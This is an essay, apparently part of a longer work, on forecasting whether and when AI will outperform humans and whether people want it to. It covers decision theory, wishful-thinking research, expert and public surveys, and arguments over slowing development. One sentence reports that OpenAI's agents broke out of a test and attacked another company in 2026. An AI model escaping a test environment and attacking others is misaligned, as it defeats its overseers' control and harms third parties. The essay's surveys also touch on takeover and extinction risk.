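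In Voros's version, a *possible* future might happen, though perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet. His example is a spacecraft with a warp drive. A *plausible* future could happen given what we now know about physics and society, and a *probable* one is likely, usually because current trends lead to it. Each class contains the next, so every probable future is also plausible and possible. A *preferable* future is one that someone thinks ought to happen, and it can be anywhere in the cone, from what current trends are likely to bring to something that most people consider ridiculous.

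These are all judgments people make now, and they can change. Voros mentions the first Moon landing, which seemed preposterous, then was planned, and then became history. Views of a machine that writes a passable history essay changed in much the same way, and teachers who never wanted one had to accept that it was possible, then probable, then real.

Decision theory makes the distinction more exact by treating probability and value as separate inputs. For each action, we list its possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its value to the person choosing, and add up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total.

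Suppose a retraining programme for office workers costs 5 units. If AI takes over most office work by 2035, the programme prevents 50 units of hardship; otherwise it achieves nothing. If the chance of this takeover is *p*, the expected gain is 50*p* − 5, so the programme is worth its cost when *p* is above 10%. An official who cares twice as much about the hardship would count it as 100 units, so for her the programme is worthwhile above 5%. If she and a colleague who counts the hardship as 50 units both put the chance at 7%, she votes for the programme and he votes against it.

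Anyone who inferred their forecasts from their votes would get them wrong. She thinks there is a 93% chance that AI won't take over office work. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning thoroughly for the early arrival of AGI even if it seems unlikely, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan.

### The same sentence as a forecast, a hope, a warning and a target

Four people might each say "AI will do a doctor's job by 2035" and mean different things. A forecaster thinks this is very likely, and would pay most of a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. A patient with an untreatable illness is expressing a hope, and might admit that he would pay only ten cents for the same ticket. The head of a doctors' union is warning her members so that they will do something about it. The head of a medical AI company is announcing what he intends to build.

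You can tell these statements apart by asking what would make each speaker take theirs back. The forecaster should change her mind if progress slows. Slower progress gives the patient no reason to stop hoping, but he might stop if he learned that AI doctors would treat people like him badly.

A small chance of disaster may be enough to justify a warning, so a warning can be right even if the disaster never happens. Hinton gave both a warning and a forecast when he said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. A headline saying that he predicts human extinction would leave out the 90% chance that it doesn't happen in that time.

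Companies' targets are especially easy to mistake for forecasts because they come with dates. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. We can infer from this what the company is trying to do and that it probably considers success possible, but not how likely it thinks success is. A company might sensibly choose a target it has a 30% chance of meeting, because aiming high gets more out of its staff, or one it is 95% sure of meeting, because it doesn't want to disappoint investors. March 2028 therefore doesn't belong in a table of median dates unless OpenAI says it is the company's median.

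### Three bad inferences

An outcome can be inevitable without being good, as death is. So even if AI will outperform humans whatever anyone does, that isn't a reason to welcome it, though some people argue that it is. If an outcome is certain, it makes sense to prepare for it and is pointless to spend money trying to stop it, but people can prepare for something without approving of it. A forecast of 80% or 90% also leaves some chance of a different outcome, and that chance may depend partly on what people do.

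Some people argue that an outcome won't happen because it would be terrible. For example, they might say that AI can't take everyone's job because then nobody could afford to buy what companies sell. That would be a disaster for companies as a group, but each company could still try to save money by replacing its own staff. The argument is stronger if its proponents explain who would prevent the disaster and how. "Governments would ban such systems once unemployment reached 20%" is a forecast about governments, and we can test it against how they have dealt with unemployment before.

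The third bad inference is that something is near because you want it. The patient's wish for an AI doctor doesn't speed up the research. But a wish can affect the outcome when the person has some control over it. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) gives the example of a runner who trains harder because she wants to win a race. Her desire makes winning more likely, so she is right to take it into account. OpenAI can likewise count its own determination as a reason to expect success by March 2028. How strong a reason that is depends on whether effort and money are enough or the project also needs an idea that nobody has had.

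### Does wanting something make people expect it?

People tend to expect what they want. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. In a study of more than 1,000 football fans, 93% expected their team to win the match they were about to watch.

But this doesn't show that the wish causes the expectation. As Krizan and Windschitl point out, someone who learns that a candidate is thoughtful may both like him more and think him more electable. Or the expectation may come first, if people move to the side they think will win. The same problem arises with expectations about AI. Someone who believes that AI will soon cure most diseases has reason both to expect powerful AI early and to want it, and neither needs to have caused the other.

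To separate cause from effect, an experimenter has to control which outcome people want. In the classic experiment, from 1951, children drew cards from packs after hearing what share had pictures. Drawing a picture won them a point with some packs and lost them one with others. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. The effect is smaller in adults. In a repeat with students, 61% predicted a marked card when they wanted one and 48% when they didn't, averaged over packs with different shares of marked cards.

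Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such experiments, leaving out any in which people had real control over the outcome.

| What people predicted | How they answered | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes or no | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
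| Contests and other realistic events | Probability | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

If wanting an outcome raises the share of people who predict it from 40% to 60%, the odds of predicting it become about 2.26 times as high. This effect is large, but it disappears when people state a probability for the same kind of game. For contests and other realistic events, wanting an outcome has only a small effect on the probability people give it. If the standard deviation of their estimates is 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations is a shift of 4 points.

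A likely explanation for this pattern is that people guess in the direction they prefer when they have nothing better to go on. If half the cards have a mark, "yes" and "no" are equally good answers, so people might as well choose the pleasant one. If they have to give a probability, they can repeat the 50% they have just heard. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) describes later experiments that support this. Making some answers to trivia questions more profitable had almost no effect on participants' predictions, except on questions so hard that both possible answers seemed equally plausible.

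The evidence has serious gaps. The 2009 article counts only 30 experiments on the subject, mostly about games of chance, and none of them asked for yes-or-no predictions about realistic events. The results for realistic events also vary a lot. In a darts contest between two arbitrarily chosen teams, people rated their own team's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team rated it. But in a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy subjects such as fast food and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music, so wanting the teammate to win had no overall effect.

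Most studies also looked at pleasant outcomes such as winning a lottery, according to the neuroeconomist Jan Engelmann, quoted in Neuroscience News. That limits how far their findings apply to AI, which many forecasters fear.

*Not by desire alone*, a later study of the causes of wishful thinking about the future, says that newer experiments have eased earlier doubts about whether the bias exists. The bias appeared when researchers assigned people's desires at random, and also when they offered rewards of up to $50 for accuracy. Wishful thinking is probably real, but its usual size is uncertain.

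Forecasts of AGI are in some ways a good place to look for wishful thinking. Forecasters can't calculate the probability of AGI the way they could calculate the chance of drawing a marked card from a deck, and many people who name a year are close to guessing. Krizan and Windschitl also argue that people restrain their wishes when they know they will soon be proved right or wrong, and that restraint is mostly absent from a forecast for 2050. But none of the experiments discussed here involved forecasts decades ahead, so we can't use their results to estimate how many years a hopeful person's date is off by.

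### Do AI forecasters predict what they want?

Avoiding death is one of people's strongest wishes, and AI might make it possible by curing diseases or even copying minds into computers. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, reportedly collected public predictions of such copying and found that each forecaster expected it around the time they would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, generalized this into the *Maes–Garreau law* that people predict exciting technologies for the latest date at which they could still benefit from them. Maes's data no longer exist, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

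Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of that date. If predictions were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, about 17% would fall in that ten-year window, so 22% is hardly suspicious.

The correlation between predictors' ages and how long they expected to wait was only −0.017, which AI Impacts also counts as evidence against the law.

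Both results are good evidence that AI forecasters don't base their dates on when they expect to die, but weaker evidence against wishful thinking in general. Human-level AI wouldn't necessarily save anyone's life, so the wish to survive may influence forecasts of it less than forecasts of copying minds. People can also want AI for reasons that have little to do with their age, such as money or curiosity. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

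Some existing results suggest that people don't simply predict the future they want. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI group expected AI earlier than the most-cited authors but was also more worried about catastrophe. Many of the forecasters who give the earliest dates today, such as Kokotajlo, are also among the most worried, though wishful thinking would lead them to give late dates. Fear may still make people expect what they fear, or people may become afraid because they expect AI soon.

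### Who enters the field, and whose predictions we hear

Forecasts can lean towards early dates even if nobody's wishes affect their beliefs. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed students are choosing a career. Half expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second become AI researchers, the field gains 150 people who expect AI early and 50 who expect it late. A survey of these new researchers would find 75% expecting early AI, compared with 50% of all the students.

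AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers probably expect human-level AI too early because optimists are more likely to enter the field, and that this bias is stronger among people who work specifically on AGI. In its edited version of Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median among other AI researchers, and people outside AI expected it several decades later still. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias. Most of the predictions we have come from AI or AGI researchers, including 29 of the 41 statements since 2000.

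AI Impacts acknowledges that the gaps might instead show that researchers know more. Later results suggest that knowledge explains some of the difference, because the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament. So it would be a mistake to correct researchers' dates by adding two decades. There is also little sign that a long career in AI makes people more optimistic about it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that time in the field had no significant effect on when researchers in the 2023 survey expected HLMI.

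Selection can also favour worried people. In the same survey, 41% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 68% of those who had thought little about them. Thinking about these effects may have made people less hopeful, or people who were already worried may have thought about them more.

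Published predictions may also be a biased sample of the predictions people hold. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. The books therefore contain five predictions, with an average date around 2025, although the average for all ten writers is around 2050.

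### Money

Anyone selling AI products or shares in an AI company gains if other people expect powerful AI soon. Some of the evidence forecasters rely on comes from companies with a stake in what it shows. Sarma and colleagues give the example of the FrontierMath test. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this. It became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Outsiders therefore had reason to trust the score less, although this doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access.

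Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 model for conversation and entered it in a public ranking. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released. A forecaster who trusted the ranking could have made a forecast that suited Meta, even with no financial interest in doing so.

A founder who sells shares gains when buyers believe his forecast, even if it is wrong. But an investor who spends her own money on data centres loses it if AI disappoints, so she has a strong reason to get the forecast right. This is why Sarma and colleagues count investment as one of the more robust signals of what the industry expects, though they warn that markets can be irrational. An investor may also be betting only that she can sell to someone more optimistic before AI disappoints.

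Some incentives favour later dates. A company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer officials to think that dangerous AI is far away, and a critic who has built a career on calling AI overhyped has something to lose if it isn't. Organisations that work on AI risk find it easier to raise money if people expect AI soon, even though they want a very different outcome from the companies. To measure the effect of money, researchers could follow people who join or leave AI companies and see whether their forecasts change more than those of similar people who stay where they are. But new employees also learn things that outsiders don't know, which could change their forecasts regardless of salary.

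### What a motive tells us

Someone's motive for predicting that AGI will arrive in three years doesn't affect whether it will. A company leader with a billion dollars at stake can be right even when a disinterested philosopher disagrees. A motive is a reason to give less weight to what someone says, but usually not a reason to believe the opposite.

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within three years. A disinterested expert would say it is coming 60% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it isn't, so her announcement should raise our probability to 60%. A company leader with an interest in early dates would say it is coming 90% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it isn't, so his announcement should raise our probability only to 27%. If he would say so regardless, our probability should stay at 20%.

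In this example, the leader's motive also makes him more convincing when he speaks against his own interest. If he says that AGI will not arrive within three years, our probability should fall to about 6%, compared with 10% if the disinterested expert says so.

This only applies when we have nothing to go on except the speaker's word. If he gives reasons, we can check them. Anyone can repeat a calculation that uses a published doubling time and a stated threshold, and get the same result. Motives matter more when the important evidence is secret, as with the parts of METR's report that Anthropic redacted, or when a forecast rests on a judgment, such as how much one new model has impressed the forecaster.

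### Is "outperform" already a value judgment?

The two questions arguably can't be fully separated, because whether an AI outperforms humans depends partly on which work we think matters. An AI might be better than nurses at the tasks that take up 70% of their time, such as keeping records and checking doses, but worse at calming frightened patients and sitting with the dying. Someone who counts hours would say that it outperforms nurses, while someone who thinks comforting people is the most important part of nursing would say that it doesn't.

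Common definitions of AGI contain judgments of this kind. Sarma and colleagues use "most economically valuable work", much as OpenAI's founding charter does, and LEAP counts only economically useful tasks. Raising one's own children is some of the most important work people do, but nobody pays for it, so an AI could meet such a definition without being good at it. Sarma and colleagues also note that there is no agreed way to combine AI's very uneven abilities into a single measure.

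AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) avoids having to weight tasks by requiring machines to be better at all of them. But somebody still has to decide what makes a poem, lesson or court judgment better than another, and people who want different things from a school will disagree about which teacher is better.

The objection is right that values help decide which question we ask, but once we have fixed the question, its answer doesn't depend on what we want. Someone who would rather judge hospitals by patients' comfort can still accept a government's figures on survival rates. Likewise, two people who disagree about what matters in nursing can agree that AI has a 70% chance of keeping better records than nurses by 2030 and a 20% chance of being better at comforting patients. They only need to state both forecasts instead of arguing over which one should count as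 "outperforming" nurses.

Forecasts are harder to separate from preferences when "outperform" is vaguely defined. A person who dislikes the idea of AI outperforming doctors can respond to each new success by deciding that it wasn't the important part of medicine, and an enthusiast can dismiss whatever AI still can't do as a detail. Their wishes then affect their forecasts through how they define the word, even if they estimate AI's abilities correctly. A resolution criterion prevents much of this, though LEAP's leaves some room for it because the panelists themselves vote on whether AGI exists.

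## Whether people want AI to outperform humans

In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how AI would affect humanity in the long run, and 48.5% expected a fairly good or very good effect. Playtech reports that 39.2% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. About 50 people expected good effects and about 56 wanted a slowdown or halt, so some must have given both answers. The overlap is probably much larger than the minimum of about three people, because an overlap that small would require almost everyone who didn't expect good effects to want a slowdown or halt.

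A researcher can consistently expect AI to do good and want it to outperform humans one day, but only if it gets there slowly and someone has first shown that it is safe. Pollsters ask about all of these views, and people often quote the answer to one question as if it answered the others.

### What people expect

In 2023 AI Impacts told researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, and asked how positive or negative its overall long-run effect on humanity would be. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results for 2,704 people.

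| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people quickly coming to flourish far more | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. But almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and more than half of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The optimists therefore disagreed about how safe it would be.

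AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and, as Portfolio reports, 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave a chance of at least 10%, barely enough to make 10% the median.

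People often misquote this result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superhuman AI with today's methods, told the broadcaster TVW that the median researcher saw roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, which some respondents may have thought more likely than extinction.

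Other questions mix probability with value. In 2024, 83% of researchers thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out that a scenario might concern people because it would be especially disastrous or especially likely, and that the answers don't distinguish these reasons. Many researchers may think false information would do less harm than such an AI but be almost certain that it will spread.

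In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% forecast a somewhat or very positive effect, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

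Most of these people were probably not describing a world in which AI outperforms humans. The experts' median answers about AGI imply only about a one-in-three chance that it arrives within those 20 years. A panelist could therefore expect useful but limited AI to make those 20 years good and still dread what comes after.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in 2025 that 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. Its figure for experts is close to LEAP's, but its figure for the public is 25 points lower than LEAP's. Public opinion probably didn't improve that much in about a year, so the difference between the surveys more likely comes from their samples or answer options. We can be fairly confident that the public is less hopeful than the experts, but not about how many Americans are hopeful.

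Many Americans also fear that AI will destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. 53% of them called this outcome somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on another poll from September 2026, after several AI researchers had publicly warned of extinction. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of it. The 53% and two-thirds figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call that a moderate risk but shouldn't call extinction likely.

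People's answers about such remote possibilities also depend heavily on how pollsters ask. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. A poll that offers only answers such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely" can't detect such differences.

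### How to expect a good result and not want it

Carla and David agree on what would happen if someone built AI that outperforms humans today. They see a 60% chance that it turns out well, a 30% chance that it makes little difference, and a 10% chance of catastrophe. They count a good result as +1 and a neutral one as 0, the same as a world without such AI. But Carla counts catastrophe as −20, and David counts it as −5. Weighting these values by their probabilities shows how much each of them wants this AI:

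Carla: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.4

David: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.1

Carla and David both think a good result from AI is six times as likely as a catastrophe, so a pollster who asked whether AI would do more good than harm could count both as optimists. But Carla would rather nobody built it, while David is slightly in favour. With these probabilities, people support building it only if they think a catastrophe would be less than six times as bad as a good result would be good.

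Suppose waiting gives researchers time to cut the chance of catastrophe to 2% and raise the chance of a good result to 68%.

| | Value of catastrophe | Build it now | Build it after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | −20 | −1.4 | +0.28 |
| David | −5 | +0.1 | +0.58 |

Carla now wants the AI too, though her values haven't changed. David also does better by waiting, unless he values the lost years of benefits at more than 0.48. So two people who disagree about building the AI today might both vote for a delay.

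We can do the same calculation with the researchers' mean answers from 2023. Suppose an extremely good effect counts as +5, a good one as +1 and a bad one as −1. Weighted by their probabilities, these add up to 1.26. The researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a 9% probability, so HLMI is worth having only if such an outcome is no worse than −14 (1.26 divided by 0.09). If extinction is more than about three times as bad as rapid flourishing is good, the average forecast of these mostly hopeful researchers is a reason not to want HLMI. The survey collected probabilities but not values, so we can't tell how many of them would agree.

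### Whether people want it at all

People can like the AI they have without wanting AI that outperforms them. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles asks why people who fear extinction from AI keep using it, but one person's use of a chatbot barely affects the risk. These people may also see a tool that drafts their emails as quite different from a system that could run the company they work for.

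The most direct evidence on what Americans want comes from campaigners. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

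The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

The 64% includes both people who might want superhuman AI after enough testing and people who would refuse it however safe it was. The result also may not apply to HLMI. Someone could accept machines that do every job slightly better and more cheaply than people but oppose a machine far more intelligent than any human, for example because they think people could control the slightly better machines but not the far more intelligent one.

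### How fast

In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. Of the 675 who answered, 38.4% chose faster progress, 34.7% chose slower progress and 26.9% chose the current speed. With so few respondents, the lead for faster progress could easily be due to chance.

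According to Portfolio, 34% of researchers in the 2024 round chose faster progress, 34% chose slower progress, and 29% chose the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" rose from about 5% to 9%. This shift towards slowing down was small, although the researchers' median forecast for HLMI had just moved five years closer.

A researcher who chose "slower" was assuming that all projects, in every company and country, would slow down together, so nobody would gain on anyone else. She might still oppose a law that slowed only her own country. The question is also about humanity's future rather than what respondents want for themselves. A researcher with an incurable illness could think that slower progress is better for humanity but hope for faster progress for her own sake.

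In the Cybernews survey, 55% favored slowing or halting AI, far above AI Impacts' 34%. Even with only 103 respondents, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers may have become more worried in the two years between the surveys, especially after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company in the summer of 2026. But the questions also differed. Cybernews asked what should happen, while AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic, and Cybernews offered a temporary halt as an answer. We can't separate these explanations without a survey that repeats the same question.

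The public seems more eager than researchers to slow AI development. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, in which 83% of Americans supported regulating or slowing AI development. "Regulating or slowing" covers people who want very different things, such as a factory owner who wants clear liability rules so that he can buy more AI and someone who wants to shut down the data centres.

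In the same survey, according to NDTV, 65% said that American companies should pace their development even if China doesn't agree to a common speed. Their support for slowing down evidently doesn't depend on everyone doing it, although fewer would probably have agreed if the pollster had mentioned the possible military consequences.

### On what conditions

Even the best-known opponents of superhuman AI mostly attach a condition to their opposition. The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about building superhuman AI with present methods, as International Business Times Australia explains. Scher likewise said that things would go catastrophically wrong "with our current methods and our current understanding". Neither statement rules out building it with methods people understand well enough to control.

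How strict such a condition is depends on the evidence it requires. Nobody can prove that a new kind of machine will never cause harm, so someone who insists on mathematical proof is in practice asking for a permanent ban. Carla would need much less evidence. If the neutral outcome keeps its 30% chance, she is in favour once the risk of catastrophe is below about 3.3%. Someone who counts catastrophe as −100 would need that risk to be below about 0.7%.

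People also want different conditions because they fear different risks. When Cybernews asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of researchers chose people misusing AI, for example to build biological weapons. Another 28.2% chose effects on society, such as power concentrated in a few companies, and 20.4% chose AI pursuing goals its designers didn't intend.

A method that made AI do exactly what its owner wanted would largely resolve the last worry, but it could make misuse worse, because a terrorist's AI would also do what the terrorist wanted. People who say "only if it's safe" may therefore want limits on who may use AI, limits on who may own it, or better control of the AI itself.

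Researchers agree more about the need for safety research than about how fast AI should progress. In 2024, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher or much higher priority. People who want fast progress can support this as easily as those who want slow progress, because solving the safety problems would remove the best reason for delay.

### The case for soon and the case for later

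The strongest reason for wanting such AI soon is that it could save people who would die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI that outperforms every medical researcher could prevent a tenth of these deaths, six million more people would die for each year of delay, or 60 million over ten years.

Whether the delay is still worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the result. If ten more years cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people from 10% to 2%, they would save 640 million lives on average, more than ten times the 60 million lost by waiting. If they cut it only from 10% to 9.5%, they would save 40 million, fewer than would be lost. People who want AI soon therefore have a good case if researchers can't learn much about safety until the more capable systems exist, but a poor one if the extra years would reduce the risk by several percentage points.

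This counts only the lives of people alive now. Someone who also cares about the many people who might live in later centuries has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a ten-year delay would hardly affect them.

Others oppose a slowdown because of who would gain from it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control most of the information people receive. Some sceptics argue that rules written to prevent doomsday would favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. If so, strict safety rules could increase the centralized control that worries LeCun.

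President Trump emphasises winning the AI race against China. He has chosen to have American intelligence agencies check the most advanced models before release under a voluntary arrangement rather than a strict industry-wide requirement.

Competition could lead even Carla to oppose a slowdown. Suppose an American slowdown only let a less careful Chinese rival build the AI first, which raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12% and lowered the chance of a good result to 58%. Her expected value would be −1.82, compared with −1.4 without a slowdown, so she would vote against it even though she wishes nobody would build the AI. If the slowdown persuaded the rival to slow down too, she would vote for it. She and a supporter of the slowdown might therefore disagree only about what China would do.

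On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that he too called for slower development, and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

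Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this isn't enough. He puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and says companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, because each of them could simply stop. Whether that would help depends on what the others did next. A company that stopped would no longer add to the risk, but it would lose its influence over how the rest build AI.

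People may work for an AI company without wanting what it is building. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

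Nanda and Ladish spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. As SMARTmania notes, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. The interviews show the range of reasons for staying or leaving, but not how many employees share them.

### The case for never

Some people don't want AI to outperform humans even if nobody gets hurt. The translator who hopes that no machine will ever do her job better than she does wants other people to need her skill; she isn't afraid of extinction. In the calculation, she counts the supposedly good outcome as bad, say −1, so making catastrophe less likely can never bring the total above zero.

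People still enjoy chess although computers beat every grandmaster, and someone who no longer has to earn a living can translate for pleasure. But a translator who wants to be useful doesn't get that from a hobby. A parent would have similar reasons to mind if a machine comforted her child better than she could. LEAP found that two-thirds of the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which suggests that many would understand this worry.

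People who never want AI to outperform humans have a harder time explaining why their wish should outweigh a patient's. One of them might keep her job only because nobody is allowed to build a machine that could cure the patient. Many of them would probably support AI limited to medicine, but a system that outperforms every medical researcher may need abilities that also make it better than people at most other work.

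### Whose preference counts

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for public support as well as proof of safety. The argument for requiring public support is that everyone would bear the risk, while a few companies would make the decision and take much of the profit. Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people for their consent. Doctors need a patient's consent before giving her an experimental drug with a 10% chance of killing her, even if they expect it to help her on average.

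One objection is that the public knows too little about AI. Portfolio reports that LEAP's public panel expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. Someone who expects only a slightly better chatbot may have no strong views on how fast it should arrive.

Knowing more about AI improves a person's forecasts but doesn't make her values better than other people's. Carla and David disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits, and technical knowledge wouldn't settle that. A government could take its probabilities from the forecasters with the best record and ask the public how much weight to give each outcome. It would still have to choose between forecasters who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and those who put it at 50%, and that choice could affect its decision more than the public's answers.

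It also isn't obvious which public should decide. Almost all the polls described here are of Americans, who are about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would kill. People in poorer countries might want AI sooner, because they have fewer doctors and teachers, or later, because they expect foreign companies to keep most of the gains. Children, who have the most years to gain or lose, can't vote.

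Majority voting also ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose 60% of voters would gain a little from faster AI and 40% would lose their livelihoods. The majority would win, even though the total loss might be much greater than the total gain. Requiring everyone's consent, on the other hand, could let a single objector deny a cure to millions of patients.

Pollsters could find out more precisely what people would consent to by asking each person how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and what risk she would accept in return for the benefits. If she answers 10% and 1%, she wants developers to wait until the risk is a tenth of what she thinks it is now. Someone who answers 10% and 20% already finds the risk acceptable, and someone who would accept no risk is in practice opposed to ever building AI that outperforms humans. Today's polls could count all three as worried about AI.

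## Forecasts that change what happens

Publishing a forecast about AI can change the probability of the event it describes, because the audience includes the people who build, fund and regulate AI. Such a forecast is called *reflexive*. For example, a forecast that AI will soon outperform humans may persuade people who want this to happen later to try to delay it, and they may succeed if there are enough of them. A rain forecast isn't reflexive, because people who respond by taking an umbrella don't affect whether it rains.

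### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he describes a healthy bank whose customers hear a rumour that it can't pay its debts. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. The belief was false at first, but people made it true by acting on it. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict.

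Merton also mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal" prophecy that doesn't come true because it changes people's behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Popper called a prediction's influence on events the "Oedipus effect".

A forecast that AGI is three years away might bring it closer by attracting investors, or delay it by alarming governments. Both effects make it harder to judge a forecaster by her record. Merton warned that when a rumour causes a bank to collapse, the person who predicted the collapse will cite it as proof that he was right all along. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster, on the other hand, looks like a false alarm afterwards.

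### When a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a widely believed economic forecast would always turn out wrong because people would act on it. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied in another paper that year.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p*, and let *f*(*p*) be the true probability once people have heard the forecast. The forecast is correct only if *p* = *f*(*p*). Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such *p* exists if *f* is continuous (has no sudden jumps). A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, *f*(*p*) therefore starts at or above *p* and ends at or below it. Because *f* has no jumps, the two must be equal at some point.

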